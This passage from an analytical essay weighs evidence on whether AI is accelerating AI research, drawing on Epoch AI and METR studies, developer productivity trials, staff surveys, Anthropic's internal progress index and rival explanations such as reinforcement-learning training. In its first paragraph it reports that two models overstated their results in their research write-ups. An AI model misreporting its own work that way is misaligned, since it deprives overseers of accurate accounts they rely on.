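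Epoch AI set a harder problem in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. With thousands of dollars to spend on experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their scores are weak evidence that they can invent one.

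*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents on two questions from unpublished research, so that the agents couldn't have read the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results. Two cases are a small sample, but the failure resembles METR's finding in November that none of the AI-designed tests was useful to its staff. Models have become very good at repeating finished work, however. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which AI must rerun the code from published papers and confirm the results. Success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

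The experiments fit METR's description of AI as a powerful assistant. AI models can carry out research, replicate it, and choose well among experiments when someone has framed the question. They did badly when they had to find a new method or judge whether a result was valuable. A company whose staff supply that judgment can still speed up a great deal, but AI can't yet sustain the feedback loop in models of an intelligence explosion, where it does all the research.

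### Felt speed and measured speed

METR had reason to distrust researchers' own estimates of how much faster they work with AI. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) gave 16 programmers 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

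That result applies to the tools of early 2025 and to programmers who knew their code unusually well. When METR tried to repeat the trial, more programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and those who refused are probably the ones it helps most (METR, 2026). Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, also changed who signed up. Some participants ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long any one task took. METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

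Surveys avoid the problem of refusals but rely on people's impressions. In a May survey of AI use, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and the value of the work, because people may use AI to produce more things that matter less. It warns that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. The same month, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

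By October, Anthropic staff voting with emoji in informal polls estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her own estimate of roughly 10, which she reached by raising her range of 4 to 9 because discoveries have become harder. The agreement is weak support, because programmers in the 2025 trial misjudged their speed by a factor of about 1.5, enough to make a slowdown look like a gain, and nobody knows how large the error is with newer tools. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes interviewing employees who have thought carefully about the question, then correcting for low-value work they would have skipped without AI.

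### Other explanations for the speed-up

Even if progress at Anthropic did double, AI need not be the reason. METR rules out the obvious alternative, faster growth in training compute. More computing power for experiments is another possible cause, and the check that Anthropic dropped might have helped to settle whether it contributed. Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now try far more of them, which is the effect METR was looking for.

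The choice of tasks could exaggerate the acceleration. The index consists largely of work that a computer or a language model can grade, which is also the kind of work companies can most easily train their models on. Performance on research that depends on judgment might be improving no faster than before.

A pseudonymous writer gives a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast on the public version of the index in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length. Anthropic's rate of improvement also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. If AI research assistance caused this later speedup, it is odd that each company shows one speedup of about the same size. Anthropic may just have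 adopted the same kind of training later.

This explanation fits the public data well, and it accounts for METR's smaller estimate when it included other companies. It also shows that a new training method can double the slope for a long time without any help from AI researchers. METR saw Anthropic's internal figures on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current pace to AI, so its judgment is some evidence against this explanation. But the evidence METR relied on is redacted, and METR thinks that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025, when the break occurred.

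Part of the break could also be a one-time jump. Claude Mythos Preview, released in the spring of 2026, scored far above the old trend. Anthropic estimated at the time that progress had sped up 1.9-fold if the new trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.3-fold if it began with Opus 4.6, one model later, so the result depends heavily on the choice of breakpoint. The released models alone could still fit a single jump followed by growth at the old rate. Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models rule this out because they continue the steeper line, and that including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well, which would mean that the acceleration is real but smaller.

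### One jump or a loop

A single improvement in tools produces an acceleration that fades. Suppose software efficiency normally doubles every 4.5 months, research effort grows just fast enough to sustain that pace, and λ and β are both 1. If AI then doubles every researcher's output once and helps no further, progress at first runs at twice the normal pace. But researchers use up the easier discoveries sooner. The pace after t months, relative to normal, is

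2 / (2 − e^(−gt))

where g is the normal growth rate, ln 2/4.5 per month. It falls to 1.25 after six months and 1.09 after a year. If β is only ½, it still falls to 1.25 after a year.

Anthropic's index has risen at roughly the faster rate for a whole year. If the measurement is right, a single jump in productivity isn't enough to explain this, and something has probably kept growing faster than it used to. METR therefore cares more about how fast AI's contribution is growing than about how large it is. A growing contribution from AI would be the beginning of a feedback loop, but hiring, more computing power for experiments, or the expansion of a new training method could have the same effect on the index for a while.

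A feedback loop may also be too weak to cause runaway growth. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That requires the returns to research, r, to be above 1 under full automation, with experiments keeping up. The index has changed slope only once so far, whereas under a strong loop the line would keep bending upwards. A year of noisy scores is too short to distinguish these two patterns, because even Li's ideally informed observer needs many separate advances.

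Repeated experiments inside a company would provide better evidence than a longer curve. Each time the company had a new internal model, it could withhold it from randomly chosen teams for a few weeks, then compare how much teams with and without the model discovered per unit of computing power, rather than how much code they wrote. If each generation of models gave a larger advantage than the last, AI would be helping more as it became more capable, whereas a constant advantage would mean a one-time gain. Staff would probably resist, since some programmers have refused to work without AI, but waiting a few weeks for the newest model is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up AI.

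The company would also need to report how it divides computing power between experiments, training and running AI for its own staff, so that evaluators could separate the effects of better research from those of more resources. Taking the same measurements at several companies would test the rival explanation, that Anthropic merely caught up with OpenAI's training methods. If that is right, OpenAI has already had its acceleration from those methods and should not get another from them. If AI research assistance is the cause, OpenAI's progress should accelerate a second time as its own agents improve.
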